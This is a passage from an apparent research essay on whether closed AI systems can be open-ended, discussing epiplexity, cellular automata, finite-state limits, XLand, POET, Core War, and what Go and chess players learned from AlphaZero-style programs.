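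This reasonably explains where AlphaZero's information comes from. Training adjusts the weights to predict the moves that its search finds, so they gradually store results that would take anyone a lot of computation to reproduce. An observer with limited computing power needs something like this store to play well, though one with unlimited computing power would not.

Mathematics raises the same puzzle. An explainer on the paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, considers all the theorems that Lean can check in finite time. A short program can generate them by listing every string of symbols and keeping those that Lean accepts, so the collection is simple in Kolmogorov's sense. But someone with limited time would do better with a longer program that stores reusable pieces of mathematics, much as Schaul's sealed mathematician stores lemmas.

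The argument from limited computing power doesn't apply to the number plate, however. Unlike chess strategy, which follows from the rules, the plate doesn't follow from anything in the editing program. The data processing inequality still applies to such contingent facts, so a sealed agent can't work out one that its starting contents don't determine.

### Separating structure from noise

To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues describe data in two parts. The first is a program that models the data, and the second is whatever else we need to reconstruct the data with that program's help. The program has to assign a probability to any possible data, and be able to generate samples, within a time limit T. If |P| is the program's length in bits, the best program P* is the one that minimizes

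|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program's probabilities. The *epiplexity* S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the second term for P*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract from the data, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

Suppose the data are a million bits long and there are two candidate programs. The first is 100 bits long and needs another 900,000 bits to encode the data. The second is 50,000 bits long and needs another 600,000. An observer with enough time to run the second program prefers it, because the total is 650,000 bits instead of 900,100. For this observer the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. An observer with less time has to use the first program and finds 100 bits of structure in the same data.

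A string of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program shortens the encoding of the data by more than the program's own length.

Earlier theorists also tried to separate structure from noise, but they didn't limit the observer's time. One of their measures, sophistication, is roughly the length of the shortest program for a set in which the data are a typical member. Nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, which is often only a few thousand bits. With unlimited time, many objects that seem complex also have short descriptions, so sophistication leaves the puzzle about AlphaZero unsolved.

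### Measuring structure from training curves

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how much information the networks absorb. A network's loss here is the number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data. Their simpler method, *prequential coding*, adds up how much higher the loss was during training than it would be for the finished network:

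|P| ≈ Σᵢ [log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the piece of data at step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its data), the area is a million bits. With pure noise the loss never falls, and with a simple pattern it falls almost at once, so in both cases the area is small.

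The area is only a rough estimate of the program's length. *Requential coding* is more rigorous. A "teacher" network, usually trained on the real data, generates examples for a "student" network. At each step, the method measures the extra bits needed to describe the teacher's output using the student's predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The sum over all steps is approximately the length of a recipe for rebuilding the student exactly.

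Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the simpler method. The simpler method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. With either method, Finzi and colleagues try different network sizes and amounts of training to find the shortest two-part description that a given computing budget allows. They consider only neural networks trained in particular ways, so they may have missed a shorter description. Their comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than any single value.

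### What a pseudorandom generator creates

The clearest proof that computation can create information for a limited observer concerns information that isn't worth having. Suppose a pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. It is secure if no test that runs in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, can tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage ε(k). For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

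n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(U)) ≤ n + c and S(G(U)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where U is the random seed, H and S are this observer's time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, and c stands for a fixed constant.

For example, a generator might stretch 256 random bits into a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed is the only source of uncertainty. But a limited observer sees almost a million bits of noise and finds practically no structure. A closed computer can therefore simulate the noisy television in Hughes and colleagues' example with a short program and seed. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

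The theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so the theorem guarantees very little structure in a million bits. The proof also relies on a hidden key, which can be long, so it doesn't show that a short program can generate rich structure. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that epiplexity can exceed the length of the generating program by more than any fixed amount, but they don't prove this. The evidence that computation can create structure therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

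### Cellular automata and hidden causes

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and the rule sets the next state to on or off for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules and eight bits are enough to specify one.

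Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They tried three rules and networks of many sizes, and estimated entropy and epiplexity for 100 million tokens of output. The starting rows came from random states, but the networks received them as input, so this randomness didn't count toward either measure.

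| Rule | Behavior of the cells | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Doesn't fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three generating programs are equally short and use the same amount of computation, so neither length nor computation determines how much there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data with functions that are hard to reverse, because easily reversed functions limit how much new information can appear. Rule 15 is consistent with this, since it has a simple inverse and produced little new information. But being hard to reverse isn't enough. Rule 30 is probably very hard to reverse, and it still gave the networks nothing to learn over 48 steps.

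Another set of experiments hid part of the cause from the network. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the murderer's name. Prediction can therefore require a skill that the author did not use to write the book.

In one test, the networks predicted four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. We would expect this exponential growth if the networks were testing all 2^h possibilities and ruling out those that conflicted with the cells they had already seen. Epiplexity rose as the networks had to infer more hidden cells, although generating the data required no inference.

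An easier version used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, in which each symbol's probability depended on the one before. The networks received all, some or none of these probabilities and had to estimate any missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when they received only some, because they then had to learn both to use the given values and to estimate the rest. The generating program had the full table of probabilities, so it never needed to estimate any.

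### Learning gliders in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A programmer can write these rules in a few lines of code.

Suppose an observer sees a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells and wants to know what it will look like 4,000 steps later. Applying the rules to every cell at every step takes 16 billion updates. An observer with enough computing power to do this needs only the rules, but one with less has to look for regularities. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing touches it, and three live cells in a row keep switching between horizontal and vertical. A glider, which consists of five live cells, returns to its original shape every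 four steps, one cell farther along a diagonal. An observer who recognizes a lone glider can therefore move it 1,000 cells diagonally and skip the steps in between.

Gliders also collide, so the observer needs to know what happens when two of them meet or one hits a block, from each direction and at each moment in the glider's cycle. Each of these facts makes the observer's program longer, but in the two-part description a fact is worth including if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the program. The observer's best program could therefore be much longer than the rules and consist mostly of facts about gliders and other objects that appear nowhere in the rules.

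Finzi and colleagues expect the number of useful patterns to keep growing as the grid grows. They haven't proved this for the Game of Life, and proving it would probably be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns. Instead, they tested the idea with rule 54, which also has gliders. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the intermediate rows first. At low computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they were learning more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

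More computing power can thus make structure disappear, and the oracle in Hughes and colleagues' Go example is an extreme case of this. Finzi and colleagues expect the effect to be unusual with natural data.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to financial markets, warns that the epiplexity of data from a simulated market crash can collapse once a model has the simulator's code. Until then, the data can teach the model something. But the chess example suggests that knowing a program helps an observer only as far as the observer has the compute to run it. AlphaZero had the rules from the beginning, and this didn't make chess trivial.

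### Useful structure

An agent could extract a great deal of structure and still learn nothing that anyone cares about. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. One of their experiments used records of human chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position. The second gave the final position first, so a network had to work out how the game could have reached it. The second format led to higher entropy and epiplexity, except at small computing budgets.

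They then trained networks from both groups on two new tasks. The networks that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but no better at solving chess puzzles. So rearranging data can change what a network learns even when it adds no content. But the extra structure helped with only one of the two tasks, and a closed system would still need a way to find out which structure is worth having.

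Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) take this objection further in *Compositional Objectives*. They studied a fast approximation of epiplexity that other researchers had designed as a training goal, and proved that two representations of the same data can get exactly the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing.

They also trained networks on about 1.3 million photographs. When they trained with the approximate epiplexity score, showing the observer partly hidden images instead of whole ones, without changing anything else, raised image classification accuracy from 3.2% to 7.0%. A network rewarded for predictability instead reached only 3.3%, yet an observer could predict its representations far better, with an 84% reduction in error compared with 19% for the most accurate network. These accuracies are all low, and the experiments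 tested an approximation instead of the measure Finzi and colleagues use. The proof is stronger evidence, but it supports a limitation they had already acknowledged.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, while a learner must also use resources to acquire that structure in a limited time. This point applies more to the definition of epiplexity than to the estimates, because the definition requires only that a good program exist, while both estimation methods count the computation used in training.

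### Endless structure

High epiplexity doesn't make a stream of data open-ended either. The rule 54 examples all came from one distribution, so the stream fails Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, as the noisy television does. The rule 54 stream stays learnable for much longer than the television, because the network has much more to learn before its loss levels off.

A fixed dataset also has a limit. For data on which a network's loss falls in the usual way, as a power law with exponent β, Finzi and colleagues estimate that epiplexity approaches

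S = [β / (1 − β)] · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

as computing power grows, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and D₀ is a constant for that kind of data. With β = 0.28, a value that other researchers measured for language models, ten times as much data gives only about five times as much structure. The total can keep rising if the dataset keeps growing, but each new token adds less on average. Even this assumes that the power law continues forever, which it wouldn't for a rule simple enough to learn completely.

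An open-ended system would have to keep moving on to new data in which an observer who has learned from all the earlier data can still find structure. Finzi and colleagues define a *conditional* epiplexity, which can measure how much structure remains in new data for an observer who already has a given model. They leave this use of it to future work, but it captures the combined requirement of learnability and novelty better than a single total does.

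With rule 54, for instance, a closed system could set the task of predicting 50 steps ahead, then 100, then 200. Each task might be harder for a frozen model than the last, and practice on shorter runs might help with longer ones. But once the observer learned to apply the rule step by step and had enough time to do so, it would learn nothing new from longer runs, even though they took more work. Chess can keep an observer learning for longer because running minimax to the end takes too much computation, and because in self-play the opponent changes as the agent improves. How much longer depends on how much there is to discover in the game.

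## How far does the richness of the environment limit the agent?

An agent in a closed system can discover only what its world contains. A richer world can keep it learning for longer, just as chess keeps people learning for much longer than tic-tac-toe does. A counting argument shows that no finite machine can keep an agent learning forever, but the limit is usually too remote to matter in practice. In the worlds researchers have built, novelty has tended to run out much sooner and for other reasons.

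### Why a finite system must repeat

A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it is closed and deterministic, each state determines the next, so within 2ⁿ steps it must revisit a state and then repeat the same sequence forever. A machine with three bits has eight states, so it must revisit one by the eighth step.

Having only finitely many possible artifacts rules out infinite open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the system can produce only k different artifacts, and the observer's frozen model makes the same prediction for every future position. Future artifacts can then have at most k different losses, one of which is the largest. Once an artifact with that loss has appeared, no later artifact can have a higher one. The novelty condition requires that a later artifact eventually has a higher loss, so it fails.

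A frozen model could also make a different prediction for each future position, such as giving the correct artifact a probability of 1/2 at the next position, 1/4 at the one after, and so on. Its loss would then grow without limit even if the system only alternated between two artifacts, because the model doesn't detect the cycle. An observer with enough memory to record the whole cycle and recognize it could predict everything that followed. True randomness would prevent exact repetition, but it wouldn't increase the number of different artifacts that fit in the system's memory.

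Even so, a system can be open-ended for a very long time. A short line of text takes up about 300 bits, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A machine that went through a billion states per second would need about 2 × 10⁸¹ seconds to visit them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But a system can go through a vast number of states without staying novel, like the agent that sets itself the goal of counting ever higher.

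In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) conjecture that no finite discrete system can be open-ended in theory. They call a system "effectively open-ended" while it still has room for new kinds of things. They expect this room to run out quickly in simulations where parts combine into larger wholes, as molecules form cells and cells form animals. If each whole is made of m parts from the level below, and wholes don't share parts, one whole at level k uses mᵏ basic units. With m = 100, a whole at level four needs 100 million units, so a memory with a billion units has room for ten, which is too few for natural selection among them to work well.

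### How a part can outlast its own limit

An agent is one part of a closed system, and a part can go longer without repeating than it could by itself. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, using elementary cellular automata, the rows of on-off cells from the earlier discussion of epiplexity. A row of w cells with a fixed rule and no outside influence must repeat within 2ʷ steps. Adams and colleagues coupled one row, the "organism," to an "environment" that could change the organism's rule as it ran.

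Under the paper's definitions, the organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states or its sequence of rules goes on for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating. It shows *innovation* if no isolated row of the same width could go through the same sequence of states under any single rule. A run counts as open-ended if it meets both conditions.

Individual states still recur. A row of three cells has only eight states, so any sequence of nine must repeat at least one. The organism avoids a cycle because its rule may have changed by the time a state recurs, so the same state can lead to a different one. In one of the paper's illustrations, a system with six possible states goes through states 3, 5, 6, 6 and 4. Under a fixed rule, the system would have stayed in state 6 forever once 6 had led to 6.

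The system as a whole must still repeat if it is finite and deterministic. Suppose the organism has four cells and the environment has ten. Specifying the organism's current rule takes another eight bits, so the whole system has 22 bits and about four million possible states. The organism's cells alone have only 16 possible states.

Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing the organism's rule. In the state-dependent version, they counted how often each pattern of three neighboring cells occurred in each row. If a pattern was at least as common in the organism as in the environment, they flipped the rule's output for that pattern. In the externally driven version, the state of an eight-cell environment directly specified the organism's next rule. In the random version, each of the rule's eight bits had an even chance of flipping at every step. The table shows the percentage of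 sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Cells in organism | State-dependent, equal environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

The externally driven and random versions did well with the smallest organisms, but neither produced an open-ended run with eight cells. Adams and colleagues call only the state-dependent version scalable, because they could get more open-ended runs from it without redesigning how the rule changes. For an organism of seven cells, the percentage of open-ended runs rose from 0% with an environment half the organism's width to 5.34% with one 2.5 times its width. Even in this version, the percentage fell when the organism and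 environment grew in proportion, so its success depends mostly on making the environment larger relative to the organism.

A follow-up by Adams, who co-wrote the earlier study, makes its result look less general. In *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2021), she let both rows change their rules. She found no open-ended runs when each row's rule depended only on the other row's state, or when it depended on both states together. Open-ended runs appeared when a random choice at each step determined which states the rule would depend on. However, she tested only rows of three cells, and in the earlier study random changes also worked fairly well at that size but failed at larger ones.

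Both studies also define open-endedness much more weakly than Hughes and colleagues do. They require only that a sequence be long and different from what a fixed rule produces, so an observer may learn nothing from it. The studies do show that an agent in a closed system isn't limited by the number of its own states, provided that it responds differently when a situation recurs and its environment is large enough.

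### Worlds with many tasks and few surprises

A tic-tac-toe board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, since each of its nine squares is empty or contains an X or an O. A program can store the best move for every one of them. A Go board has 361 points and up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², which is too many to store in a table. But the number of situations is a poor measure of how rich a world is. There are infinitely many addition problems, and a child who learns one method can solve them all. A world stays interesting only if its new situations keep requiring new skills or ideas. How soon they stop requiring them also depends on the observer's computing power.

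XLand 2.0, the simulated world in which DeepMind trained AdA, has over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). Each task combines a physical layout with a game, which has a goal and rules about objects. For example, one rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube disappear when they come close together, and put a purple cube in their place. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The 25 billion tasks that Hughes and colleagues mention are the training pool, which the team made by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games.

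A program selected tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, and these became more complex as AdA improved. But AdA's time horizon was only about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues say it would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computation. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network.

The team's experiments support both explanations. Networks of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the larger network benefited more from the larger pool. When two pools were the same size but one had simpler tasks, the simpler tasks limited how much a larger network could gain. However, these experiments measured scores, and a score can level off while an agent's behavior is still changing, so the one-month figure is only a rough estimate of AdA's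 time horizon.

A large task space can also leave out something important. Human players could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Adding billions more tasks of the usual kinds would probably not have helped much.

POET, an earlier system, changes its tasks during training. It trains a population of agents, each on its own terrain, while making small random changes to the terrains and occasionally moving agents between them. As a result, some agents learned to cross terrains that agents couldn't master when trained on them directly. Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer because the random changes produce new terrains and each terrain resembles the ones it came from.

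POET is expected to level off once its agents can cross every terrain its encoding can describe. Suppose an encoding consists of numbers for the height of the steps and the width of the gaps. Random changes to these numbers can produce a wider gap, but never a locked door and a key. Making the numbers larger wouldn't help either, because at some point the gaps would be impossible to cross.

### Open languages and fixed games

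A programming language doesn't have this limitation, because a program can describe doors, keys or anything else that a computer can represent. Artificial-life researchers have long experimented with worlds made of programs, such as Tierra, where programs written in a simple machine language copy themselves inside a shared memory. Copying errors create new strains, and a routine called the "reaper" deletes programs to make room for more. Tierra produced several kinds of parasites, but Banzhaf and colleagues report that its novelty soon leveled off. New strains kept appearing, but they no longer interacted with one another in new ways.

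Coreworld, an earlier and less restrictive system than Tierra, did worse. Its programs could overwrite one another freely, and usually they very quickly lost the ability to copy themselves. Tierra avoided this by protecting each program's memory from the others.

Avida, a later system, rewarded programs for completing tasks its designers had specified. This delayed the leveling off until the programs had solved the tasks. Evolution then stagnated because nothing inside Avida could create new tasks. Both systems' languages allowed a great variety of programs, but their worlds offered only a few ways to succeed.

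In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarize:

- Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new opportunities to meet that criterion.
- Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
- The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

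Avida falls short on the condition about new opportunities because its designers supplied a fixed list of tasks. POET has a problem similar to the one in the last condition, but its representation limits the terrains rather than the individuals. No system with finite memory can strictly meet the last condition, so in practice designers can only set the limit so far out that the system never gets near it. The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a system could meet them all and still stop producing anything new.

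*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in a small world, the 1984 game Core War. The model writes programs called warriors, which fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing instructions and can overwrite one another's code, and the last one running wins. Kumar and colleagues call the game Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, although strictly speaking this would require unlimited memory.

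The search started from a single warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to the code and the simulator tested the results. The search kept the best warriors of several behavioral types, so that one early success wouldn't crowd out the rest. The best warrior of the round then joined the list of opponents, and the next round's warrior had to do well against the whole list. Some versions of the experiment used only the most recent opponents.

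Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors. They then tested the winners on a separate set of 317 human-written warriors, but never used the results to guide the search. The experiment resembled Schaul's closed system with an outside observer, although it started with a good deal of human knowledge.

Individual warriors became more general over many rounds against a growing list of opponents. When the researchers instead evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, the evolved warriors as a group could beat or tie 283 of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only about 28% on average. Keeping old opponents also reduced the cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Warriors that faced up to ten earlier winners produced 77% fewer such cycles than warriors that faced only the latest.

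But the warriors' behavior also became less varied. Kumar and colleagues measured behavior by each warrior's results against the human-written set. These results became more alike across runs and changed less from one round to the next within a run, while the warriors' source code remained as varied as before. An observer would therefore see fewer surprises in the results of battles, but would still find different ways of achieving similar results by reading the programs.

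This is weaker evidence of exhaustion than it may seem. The convergence appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some slowing was also to be expected, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing list. The measure may have added to the convergence too, because any two warriors that beat nearly everyone must have similar results. Still, the experiment suggests that a universal language doesn't guarantee endless variety of behavior when every program has the same purpose, which in Core War is to outlast the others.

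### Can mathematics run out?

Mathematics contains an unlimited number of different questions. Once a program has a table of the best moves in tic-tac-toe, it has nothing left to learn about the game. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that mathematics has no equivalent of this table, since no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Any program that never gives a wrong answer must leave some statements undecided. Another program can always decide at least one more, so no program is the best.

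Short statements can have extremely long proofs. Suppose a computable formula gave the maximum length of a provable statement's shortest proof, based only on the statement's length. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no program can do this, so no such formula exists. A sealed agent with a fixed amount of memory will therefore come across provable statements whose proofs are too long for it to store.

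Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a program can list the axioms. An agent could make more statements provable by adding axioms itself. But a proof checker like Lean can only verify what follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are true.

An agent could have an endless supply of theorems and still run out of things worth learning. Simple sums never run out, but they soon stop being novel. At the other extreme, Gregory Chaitin defined a number whose binary digits are mathematical facts but are as patternless as coin tosses. Any set of axioms that a program can list determines only finitely many of these digits, and knowing the early ones doesn't help predict the rest, just as seeing some channels of the television with a remote control doesn't help predict the next.

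Mathematicians have nevertheless spent centuries proving results that surprise them and help them prove others. This is good evidence that mathematics can stay novel and learnable for people over a very long time, but nobody has proved that it always will.

Banzhaf and colleagues note that, in the theory of computation, machines given sufficiently more time or memory can provably solve problems they couldn't solve before, and that this series of better machines has no end. But they also point out that the theory is of little help in understanding machines with realistic limits. An agent whose hardware never grows can't keep moving up the series, even though there are always more questions to answer.

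### Does building tools enlarge the world?

An agent that can write programs can make new tools, so it might seem able to enlarge its own world. Stepney and Hoverd, in *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that a simulation must be able to do something like this to be truly open-ended. In their example, simulated birds follow simple rules and form flocks, although the program has no object that represents a flock. They want the simulation to detect such a pattern while running and add it to its own code. The birds could then react to the flock as a whole, and flocks could combine into something larger. The simulation would also have to be able to add new *kinds* of concepts, much as a programming language might gain a new type of instruction.

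Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish three types of novelty by how much an observer has to change their description of the system. *Variation* changes only a value, as when a cell in the Game of Life switches from dead to live. *Innovation* adds a new type of thing to the description, such as a second species. *Emergence* requires a new concept, such as a higher level of organization. An observer of the Game of Life needs a new level the first time they notice that a group of cells behaves as a single object. People have also arranged gliders and other patterns to form a working computer inside the game, which adds a further level.

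The rules of the Game of Life stay the same throughout, so new levels can appear in a system that never changes its own code. More generally, a fixed interpreter can run any self-modifying program by treating it as data, so a system that changes its own code can't do anything that a fixed universal program couldn't do with the same memory. An agent that builds tools likewise only explores what its world already makes possible.

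Tools can still greatly change what the agent finds in the time available. Suppose a language has ten instructions and the agent needs a particular program that is 20 instructions long. The language can express this program, but there are 10²⁰ programs of that length, far too many for the agent to try. Now suppose the agent has already built two tools, each of which does the job of one half of the program. Counting the tools, it has twelve instructions to choose from and needs to combine only two, so there are 144 combinations to try.

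The same tools make other programs harder to find. If another 20-instruction program has no use for either tool, the agent must search 12²⁰ combinations instead of 10²⁰, about 38 times as many. An agent that keeps every tool it makes will slow itself down, so it needs a way to judge which ones will be useful later. In Avida and Core War, the designers had already decided what counts as useful. An agent that also chooses its own goals has to decide this for itself, so it faces the difficulty Cao and Yang call the verifier gap.

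## What have agents discovered starting from no human data?

When an agent has learned from human writing, it's hard to tell which of its ideas came from people. Agents that start with random weights and see no human examples give clearer evidence of what a closed system can discover. Their designers still choose the rules, the score and the training algorithm, but the agents learn everything else from their own activity.

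### How self-play produces new moves

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (an estimate of how the game will end). Before each move, a search explores possible continuations. It starts with the moves the policy favors but shifts its effort toward any move that leads to positions with high values. If the policy gives a move a probability of 2%, but the search spends 40% of its effort on that move because the positions that follow look good, training pushes the 2% toward 40%. Training also adjusts the value estimates to fit the results of finished games.

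Both players use the same network, so the opponent also learns to expect the move. If the move worked only because the opponent had not yet found a good reply, later searches may find one, and the network will then play the move less often.

The AlphaGo program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had trained on games between strong human players (*The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*), so it isn't a clean test of what an agent can discover without human data. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with only the rules. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won every game against leading professionals (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

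*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185. No human has been rated above 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, but this estimate is rough because programs at that level get their ratings by playing one another.

These results show that AlphaGo Zero found better policies than people had, but not that people could learn from them, which Hughes and colleagues' definition also requires.

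### What professional Go players learned

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers compared each move's chance of winning with that of the best move chosen by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

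The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose substantially. The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move at which each game departed from every earlier game in their records. This move tends to come later as the records grow, because players have already tried more sequences. But after superhuman programs appeared, it suddenly began to come earlier.

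The new moves also got better. Before the programs appeared, the move that first made a game different from earlier ones scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterward the gap was about 0.09 points, even though other moves had also improved by 0.60 points.

Several checks suggest that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. The quality of human moves still rose when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from all earlier ones by move 21. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records.

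*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

The quality score may exaggerate what people learned, however. KataGo learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, so it may favor moves in that style. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since one became publicly available in 2017. Some of this is surely real improvement, since these programs are far stronger than any person, but the score can't distinguish better play from play that is only more like the programs'.

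Shin's study gives good evidence that experts can learn from programs whose play is new to them. Hughes and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can learn from AlphaGo and so raise their win rate against it. The study supports that claim only indirectly, because it measured moves in games between people. It also didn't track how people responded to successive policies during training.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

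Schut, Tomašev and colleagues noted in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people who studied AlphaZero's chess games by hand had already noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. But people tend to notice patterns that fit concepts they already have. In the published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers searched for concepts inside the network instead.

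Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector, or direction, in the space of these numbers. They looked for a vector, with as many zeros as possible, that fitted the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred better than inferior lines from the same search at every step. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

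This produced many candidate concepts, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first removed the 97.6% that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from some example positions and apply to others. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe those concepts better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

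Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

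In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it farther, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

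The study had no comparison group that practiced on other puzzles, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The reported standard error of 0.12 for the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept looks too small, because these counts imply an error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. With the larger error, the gain would still be statistically significant, but less certain.

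Even so, the experiment comes closer than the Go study to testing the definition of open-endedness. It looked for concepts that AlphaZero acquired late in training, and some of the best players in the world found them new and could apply them. But the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters had removed nearly all the candidate concepts.

### Hide-and-seek

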